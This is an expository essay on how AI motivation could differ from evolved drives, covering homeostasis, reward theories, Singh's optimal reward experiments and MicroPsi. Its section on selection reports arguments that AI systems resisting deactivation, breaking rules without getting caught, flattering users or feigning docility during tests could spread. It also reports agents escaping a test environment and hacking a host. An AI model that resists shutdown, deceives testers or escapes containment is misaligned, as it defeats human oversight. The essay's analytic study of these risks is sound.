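# How AI motivation could differ from evolved drives

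## What are drives, homeostasis and training objectives?

Motivation is what starts, directs and stops an agent's behaviour. In animals, much of it rests on drives, which are internal states, such as hunger or thirst, that push the animal to act until it has met some need. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also look purposeful when they choose moves in a game, repair software or carry on a conversation, sometimes for hours with little supervision. But they have no body to feed, and their dispositions come from training, in which a program adjusts the system until its outputs score well on some measure. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all use the word "reward" to explain behaviour, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

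### Thirst and negative feedback

Healthy blood holds a nearly constant concentration of dissolved particles, mostly sodium salts. Physiologists call this concentration osmolality and measure it in milliosmoles per kilogram. Sweating and breathing remove water, so osmolality rises. According to *Dehydration Influences Mood and Cognition*, it averages about 287 in people who are not thirsty and about 294 when thirst develops, by which time they have lost between 0.8 and 2 per cent of their body weight as water. Before thirst develops, at roughly 285, the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete less water (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021, *Predicting changes in osmolality*). This only slows the loss. The animal has to drink to replace the lost water, and thirst motivates it to find something to drink.

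Both responses are examples of negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers something that opposes it. Homeostasis is the use of negative feedback to keep an internal variable close to a target value, called the set point. Sources differ slightly on the set point for osmolality (*Of Mice and Men* puts it at 300, slightly above the normal range of 280 to 296 in the dehydration paper). A set point does not have to be a number stored in the brain. A balance between opposing processes can hold a variable steady just as well, and the mathematics is the same.

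Satiation is the weakening of a motive once its need has been met. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* (Ryan, 2018) reports that drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation, yet animals drink about the right amount. *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026) tests how this works using sham drinking, in which water passes through the mouth but the body never absorbs it. Sham drinking suppressed thirst and reduced the activity of thirst-promoting neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, and the effect outlasted the drinking by tens of minutes. The effect faded after repeated sham drinking, so the animals had evidently learned to treat water in the mouth as a sign that water would reach the blood, and they could unlearn it. Even thirst, a standard example of a drive, therefore depends on more than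 the body's current water deficit.

### Hull's theory and its troubles

The American psychologist Clark Hull based a general theory of behaviour on drives in his *Principles of Behavior* (1943). On his account, deprivation produces an unpleasant state, called a drive, and the animal acts to get rid of it. Behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely the next time the same need arises. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* gives a clear modern statement of this idea. For example, a thirsty rat that finds water behind a door learns to push the door because drinking reduced its thirst. This let Hull explain, without appealing to pleasure, both why animals act and what they learn from.

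However, animals will work for things that reduce no drive. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* describes two examples. Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed that a sweet taste with virtually no nutritive value could reward rats, and a later experiment found that hungry and well-fed rats pressed a bar for saccharin at similar rates. Curiosity is also hard to explain as drive reduction, since animals explore when they have no bodily deficit to repair.

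Researchers also tried the reverse experiment, giving nutrition without taste. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes several of these studies. In some, rats that could press a bar to deliver food straight into their stomachs did not press it at all. In others, they pressed it but took in only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. Dogs that received a full day's calories intravenously kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese. One of the experiments also complicates the saccharin result, because neither stomach-feeding nor sweet taste sustained bar pressing on its own, but the two together did. Taste and bodily need seem to work jointly, and how much each contributes depends on the experimental set-up.

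According to Berridge, the most damaging evidence against the idea that drives are unpleasant and reward consists in reducing them came in the 1960s, from electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. When experimenters switched the electrodes on, rats suddenly began to eat, drink or mate. If the idea were right, increasing a drive in this way should have been a punishment, but the rats worked eagerly to switch on the same electrodes themselves.

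In the theory that largely replaced Hull's, hunger acts mainly by raising the value of food, and much less by causing discomfort that the animal wants to escape. Berridge and his colleagues divide that value into "liking" and "wanting". "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to receiving a reward, which they measure in rats by facial expressions such as licking the lips. "Wanting" is the motivation to pursue a reward, which often surges when the animal meets a cue. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two reward-related areas of the brain. These rats never voluntarily ate or drank, but they showed normal liking when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system increased eating but not liking. Drugs that suppress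 dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward, but not of how much they enjoy it.

Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a process that shows up in behaviour whether or not anyone feels it. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which cocaine users kept choosing a button that delivered a very low dose of cocaine over one that delivered salt water, while insisting that both delivered salt water.

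*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory, in which the split between pursuit and pleasure is less deep. In this theory, genes specify a goal once, and that accounts for both the effort to reach it and the emotion on getting it. This may well describe the ordinary case, but the rats without dopamine show that pursuit and pleasure can be separated, so pursuit is poor evidence of pleasure.

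### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014) put Hull's idea in mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set point, and reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance. For example, if stored energy has a set point of 10 and drive is the square of the shortfall, an animal at level 4 is 6 units short and has a drive of 36. Two units of food bring it to level 6 and lower its drive to 16, so the reward is 20.

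| Level before | Drive before | Level after two units | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal loses nearly all its value as the animal fills up. At level 9 it is worth nothing, because the animal overshoots and ends as far above the set point as it started below, and at level 10 it does harm. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) uses a similar squared rule with a factor of one half, which halves every figure in the table but changes no choice. The paper gives salt as an example, which animals find attractive when they are short of it and aversive when they have plenty.

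The general formula covers any number of variables. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the current levels and s₁, s₂ and so on for the set points. Then

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

and the reward for an outcome is D before it minus D after it. The exponents n and m are free parameters, and Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. With one variable the formula reduces to the shortfall raised to the power n/m, so the squared rule corresponds to n = 4 and m = 2, among other pairs. (Their paper describes m = n = 1 as Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. That is right only for a single variable. With several, m = n = 1 simply adds up the deviations, and straight-line distance needs m = n = 2, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) have it in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, where the two letters also swap places.)

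Because the exponent n exceeds m, each extra unit of food adds less than the one before. This makes the agent risk-averse, so it prefers a sure meal to a gamble with the same average. Needs also compete, because m exceeds 1, so food is worth less to a very thirsty animal. If the animal at level 4 is also 6 units short of water, then with n = 4 and m = 2 the same two units of food are worth about 11.5 instead of 20.

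Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent which maximises reward, defined this way, keeps its deviations from the set point as small as possible over time. The proof needs one assumption, that the agent discounts later rewards (gives them less weight). Suppose an animal at level 4 could go straight to 10, or could first starve down to 0 and then recover. The direct route gives a reward of 36. The detour gives −64 and then 100, which also adds up to 36, so an agent that weighted all times equally would have no reason to avoid starving. If a reward one step later counts for only nine tenths as much, the detour is worth 26 and the agent prefers the direct route.

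The model accounts for saccharin and stomach-feeding, which the original theory couldn't explain, by supposing that the brain estimates the coming fall in drive from taste and smell. Saccharin is rewarding because its taste predicts calories that never arrive, and food delivered to the stomach isn't rewarding because the animal doesn't taste or smell it. The sham-drinking experiments fit this well, since they found a learned forecast of this kind. But the assumption was added to fix the theory, and it could explain away many awkward results. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge the larger problem that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily variable, which leaves no obvious place for company and novelty.

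### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is training in which actions followed by higher scores become more likely. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a score, called the reward. The rule that assigns the reward is the reward function. Many methods also keep a running estimate of how much reward to expect, and correct it by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the difference between the actual and expected reward. If pulling a lever always gives a reward of 20 and the agent corrects half the error each time, its estimate goes from 0 to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and the errors shrink toward zero. Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons follow much the same pattern as these errors, which is why neuroscientists took up the theory.

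The standard theory leaves open where rewards come from. Yoshida and colleagues observe that in the usual models, the designer decides in advance what counts as rewarding. A chess program, for example, gets 1 for a win because its designer specified that reward. For animals, Keramati and Gutkin instead defined reward in terms of the body's internal state. Reward in animals does seem to depend on that state. Van Swieten and Bogacz discuss an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which animals learned, while short of sodium, that a cue predicted salt. The animals' dopamine neurons later responded to the cue when the animals were again short of sodium, but not when they had enough. A fixed reward would have produced the same response in both cases.

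### How developers make a language model

The AI systems that now attract the most attention are language models, which learn to predict text and then get further training to act as assistants or agents. Developers make them in roughly three steps, often repeating or mixing the later ones.

1. **Text prediction.** The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works through an enormous body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then nudges the weights so that the word which actually came next gets a higher probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability: about 1.39 if the model gave the right word a chance of one in four, about 0.69 if it gave it one in two. What comes out can continue almost any kind of text, helpful or not.

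2. **Fine-tuning.** The model goes on predicting text, but now on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour that the developers want, such as questions followed by good answers. It begins to respond as an assistant would.

3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers and something scores them. The scorer may be a second model that has learned from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or an automatic check, for instance whether a piece of code passes its tests. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

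The score in the third step goes to the training program, which uses it to change the weights. The model need not receive the score as an input. After release, the model's weights ordinarily stay fixed and its answers receive no score. "Reward" here means a number in an update rule, which isn't pleasant by definition and which the trained model doesn't necessarily want.

Drinking reduces thirst, but a correct answer usually earns a model the same score the thousandth time as the first, so the scoring has no satiation unless a designer adds it. More basically, a language model has no internal variable that it must keep within bounds to go on running. A rat dies if its osmolality drifts far enough, whatever it has learned. Answering questions does not wear out a model's weights, and the data centre supplies electricity and controls the temperature without the model's help. A long task may fill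 the limited space a model has for text, which can spoil the answer but does not endanger the model. An operator may withdraw a model that performs badly, but no level inside the model falls as withdrawal approaches. Sarosiek (2024), in *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence*, draws a related contrast between present AI systems, which optimise their performance on predefined goals, and organisms, which maintain an internal balance.

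This results from how developers build language models, and other designs are possible. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) surveys artificial agents whose designers gave them internal variables and set points. Psi-type architectures, a separate tradition, also start from needs.

### Goals without needs

An agent can pursue something without having a deficit, so it is useful to have terms for goals that don't refer to needs. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If a woman saves for the air fare to see her sister abroad, seeing her sister is the terminal goal and saving is the instrumental one. If her sister came to visit her instead, she would no longer have this reason to save.

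Someone who only watched her save could not tell which kind of goal it was. They would have to know whether she would keep saving if the money stopped being useful. The line between the two kinds of goal can also shift. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, as in reinforcement learning generally, value spreads backwards from a reward to whatever reliably predicts it. An animal may therefore come to work for a light that signals food without planning to use the light to get food, and it may keep working for a while after the food has stopped.

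## Why did evolution give animals drives instead of a wish to reproduce?

In biology, fitness is success in leaving descendants, and natural selection preserves inherited traits that increase it. But animals do not pursue food, sex and safety merely as instrumental goals that serve a terminal goal of having descendants. A hungry mouse eats because it is hungry, and it would eat just the same if it were sterile.

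Evolution gave animals drives partly because fitness is very hard to learn from. No sense organ detects it, and the results come late. By the time a mouse has surviving young, it has made thousands of choices about where to go and what to eat, and it can't work out from the number of young which choices helped. Food in the mouth, by contrast, provides feedback within seconds.

### Searching for the best reward

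Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into something that a computer can test. Their optimal reward framework keeps two measures apart. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, and the agent never sees that score. The agent learns only from its reward function r. The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the history of one life, lived by an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, and E is the average over many such lives. "Arg max" means the r that makes this average largest. To find it, the researchers pick a candidate reward function, let agents live and learn with it in many environments, average their fitness, and then try the next candidate.

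One candidate is fitness itself, a reward function that gives reward exactly when F goes up. Because it is among the candidates, the best candidate must do at least as well. Whether any other candidate does better depends on the learner and its world.

Ackley and Littman had already studied learning and evolution together in 1991. According to Singh and colleagues, that work directly evolved secondary reward functions, which are an agent's estimates of what leads to reward. Singh and colleagues instead searched for the primary rewards from which a learner builds those estimates.

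The first simulated world is a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and hunger returns one step after each meal. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

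The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. There, thirst costs the agent 0.04 per step, although thirst does not appear in the fitness measure at all. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and 0.04 was about the ideal penalty. Some other reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the agents drank a great deal and ate too little. (The bottom row seems to favour thirst, but Singh and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because the agent is so rarely in those states.)

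The water's location changed from one environment to the next, so no reward function could specify it, and each agent had to learn the route for itself. The reward function included only what was true in every environment, which was that water helps.

The paper's other world uses the same grid with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. In one version the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does in that time can raise its fitness. Even so, the best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so when food appeared they had already learned to go to the boxes.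 Agents with a fitness-based reward began learning to open boxes only then. They also tended to wait by a single box until it closed, which takes ten steps on average, while the agents with the best reward function moved between the two boxes and ate more.

### When rewarding fitness fails

Rewarding fitness alone was only slower in the box world, but it fails almost completely in another world that Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It plans with a model of the world based only on what it observes now, so it can't take into account that it has just found a corridor empty. The model keeps predicting worms where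 the bird once found them.

The researchers built the reward from eating and novelty. They defined novelty as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Novelty is therefore 0 after one step and 0.9 after ten. They then searched for the best weights for eating and novelty and averaged the results over 200 environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
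|---|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that cared only about eating usually got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The most successful bird's reward function gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as food.

These experiments show that a learner can gain fitness by pursuing something other than fitness. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens. The researchers designed the worlds to illustrate the point, and they offered novelty as an ingredient because they expected it to help. The researchers also searched systematically through candidates instead of letting a population evolve.

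The reason for the result does seem general, though. Singh and colleagues explain that the extra rewards make up for the agent's limitations. If an agent lived long enough in an unchanging world, and its learning method were certain to find the best behaviour, rewarding fitness alone would eventually be enough. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion. An agent that fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, but for an agent without that understanding, there is "evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions" such as eating and having sex. On this account, drives suit creatures with short lives and little foresight, and a system that could predict the distant results of its actions would need them less.

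### Survival comes second to reproduction

Evolution did not give animals even survival as an ultimate goal. Survival matters to selection only because it usually helps an animal or its relatives to leave descendants. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, mentions two cases in which staying alive does not help. Social insects make suicidal attacks to protect their hive, and parents risk their lives for their offspring.

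Selection can favour such risks. Suppose a bird can save four chicks by attacking a predator, with a one in ten chance of dying, and that if she lives she can expect to raise four more chicks in later years. Attacking saves four chicks and reduces the number she can expect to raise later by an average of 0.4. A bird that put her own survival above everything would fly away, and her kind of caution would become rarer in later generations. Motives can thus benefit an animal's genes while harming the animal, as the philosopher Aaron Sloman has also stressed.

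Fear of death is therefore a drive, like hunger, that natural selection tuned to the circumstances where it helped animals reproduce. It doesn't follow from being alive or intelligent.

### The cost of proxies

A motive that stands in for fitness works only while acting on it tends to increase fitness. Evolutionary mismatch occurs when the environment changes and this is no longer true. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the standard example: a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which makes people prone to obesity where food is plentiful. When food was scarce, an animal that ate as much sugar as it could find rarely came to harm, but the appetite did not weaken when sugar became cheap. Saccharin now satisfies the taste for sugar without providing calories, and contraception lets people have sex with little chance of having children.

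The thirsty agents show why learning does not correct a mismatch. Suppose someone changed their world so that thirst no longer prevented eating. Agents with the thirst penalty would keep walking to the water, though every trip would now cost them meals. Further practice would only make them better at avoiding thirst, because avoiding thirst is part of what they are learning to do. Only a change in the reward function would help, and in animals that takes generations. People can notice that a craving is bad for them and resist it, but noticing does not remove the craving. (The score that trains a language model can also differ from the goals that the model ends up with, which is a separate problem.)

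### Natural selection without genes

Language models have no ancestors that struggled to eat or mate, so they have no obvious reason to share the motives that came from that struggle. But selection does not need genes or bodies. The biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies and armies will want different agents for different purposes, so there will be variation. Developers reuse data, designs and code, and they imitate successful rivals, so new systems will resemble old ones even without anything like birth. Customers adopt some systems much more widely than others. He worries about which traits will spread. He expects owners to keep AI systems that would be a nuisance to deactivate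 because daily operations depend on them, rather than ones that are easy to deactivate. He also expects an agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks the law, because it has more options. A firm that refused to use such agents would lose business to firms that used them.

Hendrycks calls this kind of behaviour selfish, meaning only that it helps a system spread, often at others' expense. The system need not intend to be selfish, just as a lion can kill another male's cubs without knowing that this will bring him more cubs of his own.

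The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it makes no reference to biology, describes the process exactly. If copies resemble their originals perfectly, then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is a trait, w is the number of successors that a system leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose half of all AI agents are hard to remove (z = 1) and half are easy to remove (z = 0). If every ten hard-to-remove agents leave twelve successors and every ten easy ones leave eight, the covariance is 0.1 and w̄ is 1, so the hard-to-remove share rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation.

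### Wolves or dogs?

If owners instead dislike agents they can't easily remove, and the two numbers of successors swap, the hard-to-remove share falls to 40 per cent. Lewontin's conditions still hold, but selection now works against self-preservation. This is essentially Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may satisfy the conditions, but argue that the conditions don't determine which traits spread. Hendrycks's gloomy prediction relies on what blind selection has done in nature, whereas people choose which AI systems to develop and release.

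Boudry and Friederich argue that a better comparison is domestication, in which humans control an animal's reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The result depends on what the breeder wants, and other breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. An army could likewise select AI systems for lethality, so they do not equate "domesticated" with "safe".

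Hendrycks is right only if self-serving traits bring a system more successors even while humans choose which systems succeed. Competition could have this effect if it led buyers to overlook such traits in favor of performance. He argues that developers have already made a similar trade. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, but developers later gave up that transparency for neural networks that performed better. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and both flying and nuclear power have become safer under public pressure and regulation.

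I would give the aviation example little weight, because everyone notices a crash, while buyers can like an AI system's faults. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful also helps a product spread, and that training can reward sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Customers might well select for sycophancy. But a system that flatters its users won't necessarily resist being switched off, so this supports only part of his conclusion.

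Domestication also requires breeders to recognise the traits they want. Developers understand little of what happens inside a neural network, but Boudry and Friederich note that dog breeders succeeded by judging behaviour, without knowing any genetics. Judging behaviour is harder when a system understands how people are selecting it and pretends to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need to be selfish to do this, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it is less reassuring about selection's power to remove it. If testers can't tell docile systems from those that are docile only during tests, both kinds will pass.

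### Systems that copy themselves

The dispute resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. They accept that breeder-like control lowers the risk, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, but warn that systems could escape it. They also argue that a language model could find and add code that helps it replicate, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich had treated such borrowing as a reason to think AI development less Darwinian, since it mixes the lines of descent on which gradual selection works, but borrowing could have this effect and still make adaptation much faster.

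Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that whether a deployed language model deceives anyone has no effect on its future propagation. This seems too strong for a commercial product, since developers have reason to keep and build on models that users like. He is more persuasive when he argues that natural selection in the wild could produce systems with an instinct for self-preservation, but only after millions of rounds of reproduction. Developers have released far fewer generations of models than that.

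Systems that copied themselves without human supervision could get through generations much faster. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous if the copies varied and competed for computing power or money. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay argues that the boundary against this has already collapsed, citing the 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can therefore escape the limits people set for them, but natural selection would also require copies that persist, differ from one another and pass on their differences. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the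 release of self-replicating agents.

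## How have researchers built machines that run on drives?

A designer can write drives directly into a program instead of waiting for selection to produce them. Most attempts come from work on cognitive architectures, which specify how a whole mind's perception, memory, planning and action fit together. Few architectures deal with motivation. In *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014) criticize established architectures such as ACT-R for modeling "higher" functions without considering how an agent comes to have goals or to value them. They name MicroPsi and CLARION as exceptions.

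### Needs as leaking tanks

MicroPsi is Joscha Bach's software implementation of Psi theory, which the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed at the University of Bamberg and published in 1999. In both, a need is like a leaking tank that the agent refills by eating, resting or doing whatever else meets the need. The agent perceives, learns and plans to keep its tanks full. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) dates the first version to 2003–2007, when it ran agents that explored virtual worlds.

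The equations below come from a 2019 version of MicroPsi for conversational agents, which has these needs:

| Group | Needs |
|---|---|
| Physiological | sustenance, water, health (including avoiding pain), rest |
| Social | affiliation (acceptance by a group), legitimacy (keeping to norms the agent has absorbed), status, justice, nurturing (relieving another's suffering), affection (courtship), intimacy |
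| Cognitive | competence, uncertainty reduction, aesthetics |

Survival is missing from the list on purpose. Bach, in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, treats survival as an abstract concept that the physiological needs provide for. A MicroPsi agent eats because its sustenance tank is low, much as a mouse eats because it is hungry. (Such an agent might still protect itself in order to meet its other needs, which is a separate question.)

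The cognitive needs give MicroPsi an explanation of curiosity, which Hull's theory lacked. A well-fed agent can still be short of certainty or competence. Competence rises when the agent succeeds at a task and falls when it fails, so learning a skill can become a goal in itself. Certainty rises when the agent identifies an object or correctly predicts an event, even an unwelcome one, and falls when it meets something unknown.

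Adding needs in this way can make a theory impossible to disprove, because a theorist can invent a new need for every puzzling behaviour. Uncertainty reduction partly escapes this objection because Bach specifies what satisfies the need and what makes it stronger. Aesthetics, which covers both a search for order and a liking for certain landscapes, looks more like a label for whatever the other needs don't explain.

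### Urge and urgency

Every need has a value v between 0 (empty) and 1 (full), and a weight ω that fixes its importance relative to the others. An urge is the signal that a need is unmet. Urgency is a separate signal that depends on how much time remains to do something about it:

urge = ω × (1 − v)²

urgency = ω × ((k − time left) / k)²

Here k is the length of the period within which a deadline matters. The program limits each bracketed term to between 0 and 1 before squaring it. Squaring makes the agent largely ignore small deficits. A need of weight 1 that is nine tenths full produces an urge of 0.01, while one that is half full produces 0.25.

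Suppose an agent is fairly hungry and very lonely. Food will be available for another nine steps, but the only person nearby is leaving in two. With k = 10, the signals are:

| Need | Weight | Value | Urge | Time left | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustenance | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Affiliation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.32 |

The urge for sustenance is stronger, but the agent may do better to talk first and eat afterwards. The equations do not specify how to weigh urge against urgency. If the agent added them, affiliation would score 0.64 and sustenance 0.37. An agent also has reason to consider its chances of success, so MicroPsi stores a skill estimate with each expected event.

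The rate at which the tanks drain can vary. The 2019 version suggests an S-shaped curve, with a tank still about 95 per cent full a quarter of the way through its decline, half full at the midpoint, and about 5 per cent full at three quarters. An agent with this curve would feel no pressure to eat for some time after a meal, then become hungry quickly.

### Pleasure, pain and learning

MicroPsi generates a pleasure signal when a need's value rises and a pain signal when it falls. A very low value can also cause continuous pain, for instance once it drops below 10 per cent of its maximum. The program multiplies these signals by the need's weight and uses them as rewards for reinforcement learning. An agent that happens to eat an apple while hungry comes to associate apples with its need for sustenance. The next time the urge appears, it activates the memory of apples and directs the agent's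 attention towards them.

This resembles Keramati and Gutkin's model, except that pleasure in MicroPsi is proportional to the rise in value and does not shrink as the tank fills. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 gives as much pleasure as going from 0.7 to 0.9, although the starting urge is more than five times as strong at 0.3. The 2019 software reduces this difference by amplifying pleasure and pain for the need the agent is currently pursuing, with more amplification when the urge is stronger. It also has no equivalent of overeating, because the target is a full tank and the tank cannot overflow. Bach's earlier version measured deviation from a target value in either direction, as homeostasis in the body requires.

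Expected events produce signals too. The anticipated satisfaction of a need is

certainty × skill × reward / (1 + discount × time left)

so if a reward of 0.6 is certain, lies four steps away, and the agent has a skill of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.5, the anticipation is worth 0.1. For threats, the formula uses 1 − skill instead of skill, so an agent that is good at handling a danger suffers little from expecting it. These signals arise only when the agent turns its attention to the event. An agent that keeps returning to an approaching threat therefore keeps frustrating its own needs, which is a fair model of worrying.

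Bach also uses the needs to model personality. He gives each need a weight, a gain (how much a success satisfies it), a loss (how much a setback lowers it) and a decay (how fast it drains). A neurotic agent's needs for competence and certainty drain quickly and drop sharply with every failure. Extraverted and agreeable agents both have a fast-draining need for affiliation, so both look for company. The extravert gains a lot from social success and loses little from a rebuff. The agreeable agent loses a lot from a rebuff and gains little from winning an argument, so it avoids arguments. These settings are plausible, but Bach did not fit them to data about people, and the 2019 version changes some of them.

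### Emotions without an emotion module

Needs decide what a Psi agent pursues. Modulators are settings that change how it thinks and acts while pursuing it. MicroPsi has six:

| Modulator | What it changes | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | whether the situation counts as good or bad | pleasure minus pain |
| Arousal | energy, readiness to act, speed of reaction | the combined urges and urgencies |
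| Dominance | whether the agent approaches or withdraws | its competence, in general and at the present task |
| Resolution level | how much detail it considers | the current goal's urge, reduced by its urgency |
| Focus | how hard it is for another need to take over | the current goal's urge and urgency, reduced by low competence |
| Exteroception | how often it checks its surroundings instead of its own thoughts | uncertainty and low competence raise it, and a pressing goal lowers it |

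If the hungry, lonely agent seeks food, it has a strong urge and almost no time pressure, so its resolution level is high and it can plan carefully. If it seeks company, its urge and urgency are equal, so it acts on a less detailed picture. Arousal depends on all the needs together, but each extra urge counts a little less than the last because the body's signalling pathways have limits. With every other need full, this agent's arousal is about −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is still on the calm side despite its two unmet needs.

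In the program, emotions such as joy and envy are labels for states that the needs and modulators have already produced, and no separate part generates them. Joy is positive valence with high arousal, while bliss is positive valence with a high resolution level, which often goes with low arousal. More complicated emotions also involve an object. Envy, for example, involves a gap in status between the agent and someone else that no difference in merit explains. The 2019 version characterises 32 emotions this way, using about twenty dimensions, and the designers had to write each description.

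If this account is right, an agent with different needs would have different emotions. An agent that did not represent status could not be in the state called envy in Bach's model. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a general AI framework that draws on the model, treats this as an advantage. It says designers will only sometimes want to give a system rough analogues of human emotions, and that the model offers a way to think about emotions that differ substantially from ours.

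Being in an emotional state is different from noticing it. People locate many feelings in the body, such as heartbreak in the chest. MicroPsi agents lack the self-model they would need to access feelings of this kind, so their designers treat feelings as influences on conversation, posture and movement.

### How far anyone has tested Psi agents

Programmers have implemented MicroPsi in various agents, but running a model does not show that its account of motivation is correct. When Bach wrote about personality, his model was limited to simple simulations of several agents. He planned to give people and agents the same problems and compare their performance, which would have been a much better test.

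The evaluation of the 2019 version was weaker. Researchers took videos of human actors and marked the events that mattered to each actor's needs, such as a success or a rejection. The program then calculated how the actor's needs, modulators and emotions should change, and displayed the results as curves while the video played. The curves were plausible, but the researchers acknowledged that this could not establish the model's psychological adequacy. The people marking the videos also did the difficult part for the program, because recognising that a remark counts as a rejection takes a lot of social understanding.

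The model has 86 adjustable numbers, with four personality settings for each of the fourteen needs in the table and five for each of the six modulators. Plausible curves are easy to get with that many, because the model can reproduce a wide range of behaviour, including behaviour that no person shows. A stronger test would be to fit the numbers to one set of observations and use them to predict another.

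In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues formalised part of Dörner's theory, borrowed technical ideas from MicroPsi, and used the result to control a virtual robot in a game. *OpenCog Hyperon* reports related work on simple agents exploring a simulated 3D world, and on emotion models for humanoid robots and avatars. These projects show that drives of this sort can control an agent in a simple setting, but they are not evidence that a highly capable agent needs them.

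### Sloman's layers and alarms

Every goal of a MicroPsi agent either satisfies a need or avoids frustrating one. Aaron Sloman has long argued that motivation does not have to work like this. He and his colleagues at the University of Birmingham developed CogAff, a scheme for comparing possible minds by the kinds of components they contain, and H-CogAff, a version meant to resemble the human mind.

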